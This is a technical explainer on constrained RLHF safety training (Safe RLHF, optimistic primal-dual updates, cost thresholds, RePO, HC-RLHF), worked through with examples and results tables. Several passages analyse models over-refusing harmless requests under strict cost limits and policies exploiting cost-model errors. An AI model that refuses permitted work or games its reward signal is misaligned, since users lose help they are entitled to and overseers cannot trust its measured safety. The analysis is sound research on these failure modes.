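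A small example shows what λ does to the answers. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among three answers to a dangerous prompt, and β = 1. Full compliance has reward 2 and cost 2. A safe answer with useful information has reward 1 and cost −1. A flat refusal has reward −1 and cost −3. The formula gives these policies (shares rounded):

| λ | Full compliance | Safe and useful | Flat refusal | Average reward | Average cost |
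|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 26% | 4% | 1.64 | 1.05 |
| 0.36 | 42% | 45% | 13% | 1.17 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 0.13 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 12% | 88% | −0.76 | −2.76 |

With a cost limit of zero, λ is about 0.36, and the model still complies fully 42% of the time. Raising λ to 2 nearly eliminates compliance but replaces the useful safe answer with refusals. The limit determines the best λ for this prompt.

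The variance formula also implies that raising λ doesn't change the policy's answers to a prompt if all the answers it might give have the same cost. Because β divides the variance, a stronger KL penalty makes the policy respond less to any change in λ.

Safe RLHF as trained departs slightly from this theory. Its KL coefficient stays at β/2 when the rest of the objective is divided by 1 + λ. This is equivalent to solving the fixed-λ problem with a KL coefficient of β(1 + λ)/2. Raising λ therefore penalizes cost more and also holds the policy closer to the reference policy, so the proof that cost falls as λ rises no longer carries over directly. If the helpful answers to a prompt were also the safe ones, a higher λ would weaken the push towards them, and average cost could in principle rise.

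### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B and named the models from their three rounds Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference policy. As the model improved, the prompt mix included more safety prompts that it already handled well, up from 379 in the first round to 2,471 in the third, and fewer unsolved ones.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
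|---|---|---|---|
| Cost threshold τ | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate for λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Unsolved safety prompts | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Red-team prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Answer pairs with both unsafe | 44% | 21% | 6% |

Human annotators marked 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Annotators and GPT-4 also compared the models' answers in pairs, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Beaver-v3 scored 363.86 points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 237.98 points higher on harmlessness in the annotators' comparisons, and 244.91 and 268.31 points higher in GPT-4's. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that Beaver-v3 would beat Alpaca-7B in about 89% of human comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness, and in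 about 80% and 82% of GPT-4's.

Most of the shift towards safer answers came in the first two rounds. In the third, the answers mainly gained reward while staying safe. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the constraint works as intended, because a model already within its cost limit isn't pushed to become more cautious. The third round also had new reward and cost models, new prompts and an extra epoch of training, so the multiplier may not fully explain the result.

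These were large gains for 2023, but from a weak starting point, since Alpaca-7B gave harmful answers to about half of the test prompts. The evaluation set consisted largely of prompts about the 14 harm categories, public safety questions and a tenth of the red-team attacks, so the 2.45% measures behaviour under provocation, not in everyday use. None of the measures counts refusals of harmless requests. When a red-team prompt asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some, which the researchers counted as a successful attack, and Beaver-v3 refused. That refusal might be excessive, since a student could ask the same question to prepare for a debate.

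The researchers compared checkpoints from the same run, looking for one that had trained enough without overoptimizing. They screened the candidates with a small human test and the unified reward and cost models, and ran the full evaluation only on the good ones. They did this for every method, which keeps the comparison fair, but the reported scores come from selected checkpoints and are weak evidence of where training would have settled. Each round took about three weeks of annotation and checking and 10 to 20 hours of training. The project cost about $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for computing equipment.

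### Adjustable and fixed weights

Dai and colleagues also tested whether adjusting λ works better than fixing it. They trained models to maximize r − νc, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, which lay beyond the curve they drew through the fixed-weight results.

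This result is puzzling, because in theory some fixed weight does exactly as well. Let λ* be the multiplier at the solution of the constrained problem. The optimal policy also maximizes r − λ*c minus the KL penalty, so training with ν = λ* from the start has the same optimum. In the factory example, many production plans tied at the right price, and the cap was needed to choose among them. The KL penalty prevents such ties by leaving exactly one best policy for each weight.

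The same argument applies to every other weight. Suppose ν = 2 leads to a policy with an average cost of −1. If another policy had the same average cost and a higher reward after the KL penalty, it would also score higher on r − 2c after that penalty, so the first policy would not be the best for that weight. Each fixed weight therefore already gives the highest penalized reward available at its policy's average cost. Adjusting λ can find the weight whose policy matches a chosen cost limit, but it can't raise the penalized reward available at that cost.

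The simplest explanation for why the fixed weights did worse is that the grid was coarse, since the right weight might lie between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. That would explain missing the best point on the frontier, but it would not by itself explain why Safe RLHF is beyond the frontier.

A difference in the KL penalty could cause that. Safe RLHF's effective KL coefficient grows with λ, as shown above. If the fixed-weight runs replaced r with r − νc and kept β at 0.1, the two methods optimized different objectives and had different frontiers. At ν = 100 the score would also have far outweighed the KL penalty, which may be why the extreme weights did so badly. Safe RLHF gives the formula for the combined score but doesn't report whether the score was rescaled.

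Training also stops after three or four epochs, long before the optimum, so the final policy depends on the path training took. An adjustable λ can be high early, when harmful answers are common, and lower once the limit is met. In limited training time, this might produce a better policy than a constant weight would, even though both would eventually converge to the same optimum.

The frontier is also defined only by the learned scores, while GPT-4 judged the answers themselves. A run that keeps lowering an already low cost may be exploiting errors in the cost model, which improves its score but not its answers. Lowering λ when the model meets the limit reduces the pressure to do this, and Dai and colleagues credit this mechanism with avoiding over-optimization. A constant weight of λ* would create the same pressure at the end of training, though perhaps not earlier. Some of the gap could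 also be noise, since the comparison uses one judge and an unreported number of runs, or could come from more careful tuning of the new method.

Another run from Alpaca-7B, with λ fixed at the value where it settled and the same normalization and KL penalty, would separate most of these explanations. If the result matched Safe RLHF, adjusting λ would have helped only by finding a good weight. If it did worse, changing λ during training would itself have helped. Dai and colleagues don't report such a run.

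Finding the weight automatically is still worth something. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores: if a new cost model gave every answer twice the cost, and the limit doubled with it, the right λ would halve. Each round of Safe RLHF trains new models, so a weight tuned in one round may be wrong in the next. A fixed weight needs several complete training runs to tune, while an adjustable one needs a limit. (Pandit and colleagues, by contrast, fix their penalty for good.)

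### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier λ lags behind violations of the cost limit, and the policy lags behind λ. When answers are too harmful, λ rises and the policy becomes more cautious. λ is still high when the average cost falls to the limit, so the policy overshoots and starts to refuse too much. Then λ falls, harmful answers return, and the cycle repeats.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give a minimal example of this. One player controls a number u and tries to raise the product u · v, while the other controls v and tries to lower it. The solution is u = v = 0. If both take steps of size α at the same time, u changes by +αv and v by −αu. Each step rotates the pair around the solution and multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), which is greater than 1, so the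 pair spirals outward. If the pair starts at a distance of 1 and α = 0.1, one lap takes about 63 steps and ends at a distance of about 1.37, but the average position over that lap is only 0.06 from the solution.

Standard theory for methods that alternate between updating the policy and the multiplier guarantees that the average iterate approaches the solution, where an iterate is the policy and multiplier at one training step. But a developer deploys a single model, usually from the last iterate. If a run's checkpoints alternate between average costs of +2 and −2, the run satisfies a limit of zero on average, but half of its checkpoints exceed it. Averaging the policies would mean storing many checkpoints and picking one at random for each prompt. Averaging the network's weights is easier, but it doesn't produce the average of the policies.

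The constrained RLHF problem cycles less than the bare example because the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. Li and colleagues point out that the penalty helps only with the policy, since the objective is linear in λ. They show the standard method failing on a problem with one prompt and two answers. Answer A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.7, answer B has a reward of 0 and a cost of −0.3, and the limit on average cost is zero, so the model may give A at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives A 30% of the time, and with β = 0.05 it is the solution. The correct multiplier is λ = 1, where both answers have a net reward of 0.3. With a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and λ, the standard method oscillated and never settled.

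Near the solution, simultaneous updates of this kind spiral outwards only if the step size for λ times the variance of the cost exceeds β. The variance in the toy problem is 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21, so the threshold is a step size of about 0.24. The step size used was 0.6, but the standard method would have converged if λ had changed more slowly.

The condition applies only roughly to a language model trained with PPO, but it indicates what makes oscillation worse. Learned costs range over many points, so their variance can be far larger than 0.21, and a λ step that looks small may still be too large. Updating λ on a log scale adds to the risk when λ is high, because for small changes it is equivalent to a direct step of size αλ², which is 25 times larger at λ = 5 than at λ = 1.

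Dai and colleagues dampen the cycle by using the moving average of cost and a low learning rate for λ. They also pick a checkpoint by its test results instead of relying on the last one, though neither practice comes with a guarantee.

### Optimistic primal-dual updates

Li and colleagues propose a remedy called the optimistic primal-dual method, where "primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier λ. At each step, the algorithm predicts where the policy and λ are heading, then uses the prediction to make the real update. In their experiment with a language model, they reduce the method to one change, updating λ with 2g(t) − g(t−1) instead of the current violation g(t). If the violation was 3 at the last step and is 2 now, the update uses 1. This extrapolates the decline, so λ stops rising sooner and the policy overshoots less.

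They prove that the last iterate converges with suitable step sizes. The error is the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the current one plus the squared error in λ, and its upper bound shrinks by a constant factor ρ < 1 at every step. The proof assumes that some policy strictly satisfies every constraint, that all scores are bounded, and that the reference policy gives every possible response at least some minimum positive probability.

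Those conditions are standard, but the minimum probability can be extremely small for long texts. Even if every token had a probability of at least one in a million, a 512-token response could have a probability as low as 10^−3072. The theorem can therefore hold but be of little use for estimating how many steps a real model needs.

That theorem assumes the policy can assign any probabilities. A neural network can't represent every such policy, and it learns from noisy samples. For this case, Li and colleagues add three assumptions: some setting of the network meets the constraints with a margin, small changes to its parameters change its log-probabilities only a little, and each update's error is bounded. The last iterate then converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the errors.

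In the two-answer problem, the optimistic method converged steadily, whereas the standard method had cycled. Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models that the Peking University group had released from its first round. The optimistic version met the safety constraint while keeping a competitive reward. The standard version ended with worse safety, and on test prompts it scored lower on both safety and reward.

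The experiment used settings chosen to make the standard method unstable. The learning rate for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in the Beaver runs, and the policy's learning rate was about five times higher than in those runs. The experiment shows that the optimistic update remains stable at aggressive settings, but not whether it would have improved training at the original ones. The learned models that guided training also scored the results, so the comparison can't reveal overoptimization. The theorem covers a method that predicts both the policy and λ and uses a more exact policy update than PPO's, whereas the experiment used ordinary PPO and applied the correction only to λ.

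Li and colleagues also describe other ways to avoid the cycle. One solves for λ with the closed-form policy and then trains the model once. It is stable, but it relies on an ideal policy that a neural network may be unable to match. Another trains the policy almost to its optimum before each change in λ, which takes a lot of compute because it repeats most of the training each time. A third replaces the multiplier with a penalty that rises steeply as the policy approaches the limit.

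## Choosing the cost threshold

Training adjusts the Lagrange multiplier automatically to enforce a cost limit that the developer chooses beforehand. How strict a given limit is depends on the cost model and the prompts.

### What a threshold permits

The dangerous prompt from the previous section shows what different limits do. With β = 1, the reference policy chooses evenly among full compliance (reward 2, cost 2), a safe and useful answer (reward 1, cost −1) and a flat refusal (reward −1, cost −3). For each limit there is one λ at which the average cost equals it. A limit of −1 is easy to solve by hand. The useful answer sits exactly at the limit, full compliance is 3 above it and refusal is 2 below it, so the last two must balance:

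3 · e^(2−2λ) = 2 · e^(−1+3λ), which gives 5λ = 3 + ln 1.5 and λ ≈ 0.68.

| Limit τ | λ | Full compliance | Safe and useful | Flat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 41.8% | 45.5% | 12.7% |
| −1 | 0.68 | 18.7% | 53.2% | 28.1% |
| −2 | 1.15 | 3.6% | 41.1% | 55.3% |

Tightening the limit from 0 to −1 cuts full compliance by 23 percentage points and raises the share of useful answers by about a third of that amount. Tightening it again to −2 cuts full compliance by another 15 points, but refusals rise by 27 points and useful answers fall by 12 points.

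The useful answer is most probable at a limit of −1 because that is its own cost. As λ rises, a response becomes more probable while its cost is below the policy's average, and less probable once the average drops below its cost. Lowering the limit past the cost of a good answer therefore makes that answer less probable. With many prompts, each response's cost is compared with the average for its own prompt, so no single limit is best for all prompts.

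Strict limits produce refusals here only because the refusal has the lowest cost. If the two safe answers swap costs, so that the useful one scores −3 and the refusal −1, a limit of −2 gives 18% full compliance, 78% useful answers and 4% refusals. This second ordering matches the BeaverTails guidelines, which rank a flat refusal below safe advice. The amount of over-refusal under a strict limit therefore depends on whether the cost model learned that ranking.

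The KL coefficient also matters. With almost no KL penalty, the policy would give the useful answer every time at a cost limit of −1. At a limit of 0, it would still comply fully a third of the time, because two useful answers with a cost of −1 each offset one harmful answer with a cost of +2.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, show the same effect in a trained model. They trained Llama-2-7B with a cost limit of zero, using C-DPO, a constrained method that needs no reinforcement learning. They then used the Peking University group's released cost model to score five answers to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts.

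| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Spread of cost | Estimated share above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 | 71% |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the spreads as standard deviations and the costs as normally distributed. Liu and colleagues call the spreads variances at one point, but even if they are, the figure for λ = 0.4 would be 44%. They chose the λ = 0.4 model because it had the highest reward of those that met the limit, and they acknowledge that it gives more harmful answers than the λ = 1 model. When a prompt asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, the λ = 0.4 model listed the steps, while the λ = 1 model explained licences and customs clearance. Beaver-v1 also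 gave smuggling advice, despite its much lower average cost.

Setting the limit on average cost below zero can still allow many harmful answers, because safe answers with very negative costs offset them. For example, the average is −3 when half the answers have a cost of +4 and the other half −10. In general, if the limit is τ and no answer has a cost below −s, the share of answers at or above zero can be as high as 1 + τ/s. With τ = −3, that bound is 25% when the lowest possible cost is −4, but 85% when it is −20.

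### The limits that researchers have used

Dai and colleagues used cost limits of 0, −3 and −3 in their three rounds. They give no reason for these values and report no runs at other limits. They may have moved to −3 because the second round started from Beaver-v1, which was already fairly safe, so a limit of 0 might have had no effect.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, write that Safe RLHF sets its tolerance at zero, but it does so only in the first round. Their method, HC-RLHF, adds a statistical test of the finished model. They used a limit of zero in their main experiments and stricter limits in a separate one. An overlapping group developed LARA, which sets λ without training the language model. For LARA, Chittepu and colleagues chose a different limit for each of their two language models.

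| Work | Language model | Limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues, Safe RLHF | Alpaca-7B | 0, −3, −3 | None |
| Liu and colleagues, C-DPO | Llama-2-7B | 0 | None |
| Chittepu and colleagues, HC-RLHF | Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | None |
| Chittepu and colleagues, HC-RLHF | Llama-3.2-3B | 0, −4, −7, −9, −12 | To test whether training meets strict limits |
| Chittepu and colleagues, LARA | Llama-3.2-3B | −4 | The starting model's average cost is already low |
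| Chittepu and colleagues, LARA | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8 | The starting model needs a looser limit |

Not all of these numbers are comparable. Liu and colleagues measured cost with a model released by the Peking University group, but the HC-RLHF and LARA experiments trained their own cost models. A limit of −4 under one of those models may be looser than a limit of 0 under the Peking University group's.

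### Why a limit does not transfer

The scale of a cost model's scores depends partly on arbitrary details of its training. If a new cost model doubles every score, a limit of 0 is just as strict as before, but a limit of −3 now equals −1.5 on the old scale.

Regularization also changes the scale. From the second round, Dai and colleagues penalized large cost scores c by adding 0.01 · c² to the loss. Ignoring the rankings, the loss for a response that every annotator labels safe is log(1 + e^c) + 0.01 · c². Without the second term, the loss keeps falling as the score falls, so training can push the score to −10 or −20. With it, the loss is lowest at a score of about −2.8. A limit of −3 is therefore easy to meet on a scale like the first round's, but close to the score of a clearly safe answer in the later rounds. The rankings push some scores further from zero, so −3 may still have been within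 reach. Even so, lowering the limit from 0 to −3 may have tightened the constraint far more than a three-point change on the original scale would have.

The zero point also moves, because the safety labels fix it only as well as the cost model has learned them, and the model's accuracy on them fell after the first round. If most of its errors are harmful answers with negative scores, the true border between safe and unsafe answers lies below zero, and a limit of zero is looser than it looks. If most are safe answers with positive scores, the limit is stricter than it looks. The accuracy figure alone doesn't show which kind of error is more common, but a set of labelled answers that the model hasn't trained on would show this. The developer can use this set to find the score at which annotators call half the answers unsafe, and measure the limit from that score.

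The zero point of the HC-RLHF cost model is as arbitrary as a reward model's, because Chittepu and colleagues trained it on harm rankings alone. They left out the safety-label terms, which they considered an artificial stretching of the scores. They still count any score above zero as harmful, and on that basis report that at least 97% of HC-RLHF's answers are safe.

In the LARA experiments, two cost scales gave conflicting results. Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 answers per prompt from Llama-3.2-3B and kept the one with the highest reward, ignoring cost. On their own cost model, these answers had an average cost of −3.5, which would satisfy the limit that Dai and colleagues used for Beaver-v3. They also scored answers chosen by the same rule with the Peking University group's unified cost model, and described those answers as highly harmful.

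The average cost also depends on the mix of training prompts. Suppose some of the prompts are harmless, and every answer to them has a cost of −3. Without any penalty on cost, the policy in the three-answer example has an average cost of 1.05 on the dangerous prompt. Once harmless prompts make up 26% of the mix, their negative costs offset this entirely, so a limit of zero has no effect and the same policy still complies fully with 71% of dangerous requests.

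Dai and colleagues changed their mix of prompts in every round. Prompts that the model already handled well lower the average cost and make the limit easier to meet, while new red-team prompts raise the average and make the limit harder to meet. The limit of −3 was therefore not equally strict in the second and third rounds. Deployment changes the mix again, since users send far more harmless requests than a safety dataset contains, and some of them look for new ways to phrase harmful ones.

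Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Dai and colleagues trained with a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, but their plots of reward and cost use outputs where the model picked its most likely token at each step. An average measured under one setting may not hold under the other.

### Limits with no effect and limits out of reach

A limit is slack if the policy would meet it without any penalty on cost. In the three-answer example, any limit above 1.05 is slack, and the best λ is zero. Training then amounts to RLHF on helpfulness alone, but the run will still be reported as satisfying its safety constraint.

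Safe RLHF updates the logarithm of λ, so when the average cost is below the limit, λ falls gradually and never reaches zero. With the third-round learning rate and an average cost 2 points under the limit, λ falls from 1 to 0.5 in about 12 updates and is still about 0.1 after 100. A short run may therefore benefit from a penalty even if it would meet the limit without one.

At the other extreme, a limit can be infeasible, meaning that no policy meets it. The lowest cost in the example is −3, so a policy can reach an average of −3 only by refusing every time. As the limit approaches that floor, λ grows without bound:

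| Limit τ | λ | Flat refusal |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 2.47 | 95% |
| −2.99 | 3.65 | 99.5% |
| −2.999 | 4.80 | 99.95% |

If the limit is below −3, Slater's condition fails and there is no solution. In training, the violation never goes away, so λ keeps rising. Suppose the average cost stays half a point above the limit, with λ starting at 1 and a learning rate of 0.04. The rise is slow at first, but each step grows with λ, so λ explodes after a little over 50 updates unless the code caps it. The combined advantage is then almost entirely cost, so helpfulness no longer counts and the policy learns to lower the cost score by any means, including exploiting the cost model's errors.

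Chittepu and colleagues tested both extremes on Llama-3.2-3B. They solved for λ at eight cost limits, then drew 20 answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest r − λc.

| Limit τ | λ | Average cost of the answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.5 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.5 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
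| −5 | no solution | – |

Limits of −2 and −3 do nothing, and −5 is out of reach. The whole useful range is about one point wide, which would be easy to miss without looking for it. Within it, λ warns of the approaching floor. A value of 17 means that the last fraction of a point costs a great deal of helpfulness. (The averages fall slightly below their limits, probably because the method deliberately uses a cautious, high estimate of λ.)

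The floor of about −4.5 comes from the sampling method as much as from the language model, because choosing among 20 answers can only return one of those 20. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle training can reach much lower costs. Even if the policy always gave an answer that the reference policy gives once in a million attempts, the KL divergence would be ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, a penalty of only 1.4 points of reward at β = 0.1. The harder problem is finding such an answer, since reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples.

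A training run can therefore miss a limit that another policy could meet. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B at limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12 and checked the results on a large held-out dataset. Safe RLHF met the first three limits and failed at −9 and −12. HC-RLHF, which trains against a deliberately stricter version of the constraint, met all five with the same cost model. So −12 was feasible, and Safe RLHF's failures came from its training. The experiment used a single run per setting and did not report helpfulness scores at each limit, so the effect of reaching −12 on helpfulness is unknown. The models may have met that limit mostly by refusing.

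### Ways to choose a limit

The simplest choice is to set the threshold at zero. This needs no tuning and still works if the costs are rescaled, which probably explains its popularity. It makes sense only when safety labels determine the cost model's zero point. Even then, zero is a natural boundary for a single answer but not for an average over many, because safe answers can offset harmful ones, as the C-DPO results show.

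Setting the threshold below zero leaves less room for harmful answers and could also compensate for errors in the cost model, but the developer needs a basis for choosing the size of this margin. A cost of −3 means "95% safe" only for a single answer, and only if the cost model is well calibrated. The developer can at least express the margin in units that carry over to other cost models, such as a fraction of the distance between typical safe and unsafe scores.

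Another option is to set the limit at the reference policy's own average cost. The reference policy then satisfies the limit, so it is feasible on the same prompts. In the three-answer example, the reference policy averages −0.67. Training to that limit gives 26% full compliance, 52% useful answers and 22% refusals, compared with a third each before, so the model becomes more useful without a higher average cost. But this limit requires little improvement from a model that starts out harmful. Holding Alpaca-7B to its own average would have left much of its harmful behaviour in place.

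For LARA, Chittepu and colleagues gave the model with the lower starting cost a stricter limit of −4 and the other model a limit of 0.8. If zero marks the border of safety, an average answer at the 0.8 limit is more likely than not to be unsafe. They describe training the cost models on harm rankings alone, so some of the gap between the limits may come from where zero happened to fall on each scale. Either way, the limits reflect what each model can easily reach rather than what its users can accept.

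A developer can instead set a target rate of harmful answers, train at some limit, have people label the model's answers to held-out prompts, and tighten the limit if too many are harmful. In the example, a ceiling of 10% on full compliance corresponds to a limit of about −1.5, with 39% refusals. The target is easy to understand and carries over to a new cost model, though the limit has to be found again. Labeling is the main expense, especially for low rates, because finding no harmful answers among 300 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. The rate also depends on the prompts, so a target such as 2% needs a description of the prompts it applies to. The target doesn't count refusals, so a model that refuses everything would meet it.

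The developer can run a sweep, training at several limits and measuring harmful answers to dangerous prompts and refusals of harmless ones at each. In the example, the sweep would show refusals overtaking useful answers between −1 and −2. None of the four papers reports how often its models refuse harmless requests at different limits.

The choice of judge also affects the results of a sweep. When Chittepu and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 2 on Llama-3.2-3B, the Peking University group's models gave the selected answers clearly different scores, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Peking University models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities into one and that the specialized models are the better guide. But part of the improvement may exist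 only in the learned scores, because the specialized models were trained on similar data to the models that selected the answers. Human labels on a sample would help decide between these explanations.

Sweeping limits takes as many training runs as sweeping fixed weights, which weakens one of the main reasons to use an adjustable λ. However, much of the sweep can happen before training. LARA's calibration used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each from the reference policy. Once those answers are scored, finding λ for a new limit is a one-dimensional search, which Chittepu and colleagues repeated 10,000 times on resampled data in about two minutes. The same data would show roughly where a limit stops having any effect and where λ rises sharply, leaving a few limits in between worth a full training run. The calculation is only a guide to PPO training, which can find answers that the reference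 policy rarely gives and penalizes departures from that policy differently. It is also less reliable the more users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts.

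## Constraints stricter than an average

A limit on average cost lets very safe answers to some prompts make up for harmful answers to others. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, where the model's answers have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero, although everyone who sends the second prompt gets a harmful answer. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

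Training doesn't remove all harmful answers, because λ falls once the average cost is under the limit, and training then mainly rewards helpfulness. To show this, Peng and colleagues chose a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. At the end of Safe RLHF training, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe.

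Four later methods aim for a stronger form of safety than Safe RLHF does. Three of them constrain something other than the average cost, and the fourth still constrains the average but changes the penalty and the cost model.

### RePO: penalizing only harmful answers

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), the method that Peng and colleagues propose, replaces the cost with its positive part, c⁺ = max(c, 0). A safe answer then counts as zero, however safe it is. In the two-prompt case the positive parts are 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the penalty applies. The objective is to maximize

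average r(x,y) − λ · average c⁺(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The change also affects refusals. In the earlier example of a dangerous prompt with three possible answers, a strict average limit favoured the flat refusal because it had the lowest cost. With the positive part, both safe answers have a penalty of zero, and the more helpful one wins:

| Penalty (β = 1) | Full compliance | Safe and useful | Flat refusal |
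|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cost, average limit −2 (λ = 1.15) | 3.6% | 41.1% | 55.3% |
| Positive part only, λ = 2 | 4.2% | 84.4% | 11.4% |

This depends on the cost model correctly giving the useful answer a negative cost. If it wrongly gave that answer a cost of +1, the same λ would produce 42% refusals.

The average of c⁺ can be zero only if the model never gives an answer with a positive cost. Limiting this average to zero therefore requires every response to be safe, which is the rule that Dai and colleagues started from and gave up. Peng and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent when λ can grow without bound. No policy can bring the average of a non-negative quantity below zero, so Slater's condition fails and λ may not settle at a finite value. Peng and colleagues therefore cap λ, which replaces the rule with a heavy penalty that does not guarantee every response is safe.

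PPO complicates the algorithm because it trains on advantages. A harmful answer can have a negative cost advantage if the expected answer was even worse, so cutting off the advantage at zero wouldn't separate safe answers from unsafe ones. RePO instead sorts each batch by the raw cost score. Answers with a cost of zero or less train the policy on the reward advantage alone. The others use Safe RLHF's combined advantage. The penalty weight then changes by

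λ(new) = min(λ(old) + α · average c⁺, λ_max).

This λ can never fall, which rules out the cycle in which a falling λ lets harmful answers return. A high λ is also less damaging than in Safe RLHF, because it doesn't apply to answers that the cost model scores as safe.

Peng and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, using the reward and cost models that the Peking University group had released from its first round. The same reward and cost models then scored the trained models' answers to test prompts. As a separate check, GPT-4o rated answers to prompts about physical safety, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious requests.

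| Model | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| with Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| with RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| with Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| with RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

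On Alpaca-7B the two methods reach similar average costs, but RePO gives unsafe answers less than half as often (3.9% against 9.4%), as one would expect if RePO reduces offsetting. GPT-4o's ratings support the same conclusion, and they are a useful check because GPT-4o was not used in training.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as an ablation, a test that changes a single component, but several other settings differed. For Llama-3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times that of the Safe RLHF run. RePO also multiplied the reward term by 0.05 and left the cost term at full size, so with λ between 1 and 80, the cost of an unsafe answer was weighted 20 to 1,600 times as heavily as its reward. The listed settings for the Safe RLHF run include no such scaling. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF baseline was the published Beaver-v1, which the Peking University group trained with its own prompts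 and settings. Some of RePO's lead could come from these differences.

### HC-RLHF: a safety margin and a held-out test

RePO's experiments show that its models were safer, but not how confident a developer can be that a new model meets its safety limit. HC-RLHF addresses that problem but still applies the limit to the average. It borrows from the Seldonian framework, a family of machine-learning methods that return a solution only if it passes a statistical test.

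Chittepu and colleagues split the prompts into a training set and a test set. On the training set, the policy maximizes reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to

average c(x,y) + K · (standard deviation of c) ≤ τ.

K sets the size of the safety margin. It depends on the accepted probability of failure, δ, and on the number of samples:

K = 4 · t₁/√B + 2 · t₂/√n,

where B is the number of answers in a training batch, n is the size of the test set, and t₁ and t₂ come from Student's t-distribution (both are about 1.29 for δ = 0.1). Chittepu and colleagues found the factors 4 and 2 by trial. They are larger than an ordinary confidence interval needs because training checks the constraint many times, and some checks will look good by luck. With their test set of 4,000 and 128 answers per step across four processors, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, a limit of zero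 then requires a training average of −5.

This margin may explain an earlier result, in which HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12 that Safe RLHF missed, because HC-RLHF was trained to a target well below each limit. Safe RLHF might also have met these limits if it had been trained with a lower one.

The standard deviation does more than shift the target. Differentiating the training signal with respect to cost gives a penalty per point of

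λ · (1 + K · (c − average c)/standard deviation).

With K = 0.5, one more point of cost reduces the reward by λ for an answer at the average cost, by 2λ for an answer two standard deviations above it, and by nothing for an answer two standard deviations below it. Harmful outliers therefore count for more and extra safety in already very safe answers counts for less, which reduces the incentive to offset harmful answers with very safe ones. As a side effect, an answer more than two standard deviations below the average loses reward for being even safer.

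After training, the model is tested for safety on the 4,000 held-out prompts. The cost model scores its answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the true average cost. With a standard deviation of 10, the bound is about 0.2 above the measured average, so a limit of zero requires a measured average of −0.2 or lower. If the model fails, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

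The theorem says that the whole procedure returns a model whose average learned cost exceeds the limit with a probability of at most δ, which was 10% in the experiments. Several things lie outside it:

- It covers the average, so a model that gives many harmful answers can pass if enough of its other answers are very safe.
- It covers the learned cost. If the cost model underrates a kind of harm, the test will too. The zero point in these experiments was also arbitrary.
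- It assumes that users send prompts like those in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that rephrased attacks or changing habits could break this assumption.
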